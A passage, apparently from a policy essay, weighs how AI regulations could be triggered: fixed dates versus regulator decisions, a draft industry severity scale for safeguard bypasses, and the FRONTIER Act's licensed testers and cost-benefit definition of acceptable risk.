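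Under the Commission's version, the duties could have begun earlier if the standards had been ready sooner. But the Commission would have decided when they were ready, so companies would have had to guess when that would be. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, though they leave the EU with the same problem if the standards are late again. A trigger is most convincing when people outside the regulator can check whether the condition has been met.

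Scoring bypasses by severity could provide a trigger of this kind. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current draft rates a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. Anthropic proposes the scale mainly to guide developers' own responses, but a law could allow a suspension only above a stated score, assigned by an independent body. If the companies kept control of the scale, they could set it so that hardly any bypass counted as severe.

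Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organisations would check whether each of the largest developers it covers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These organisations could change their test methods as the technology changed, and the official in charge could revoke the licence of one whose methods had become obsolete. Fathom praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law.

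But the bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and $30 billion in expected harm would fail. If businesses came to depend on it and its expected benefits rose to $40 billion, it would pass without having become any safer. A regulator could follow this procedure faithfully and still become more lenient as the industry grew.
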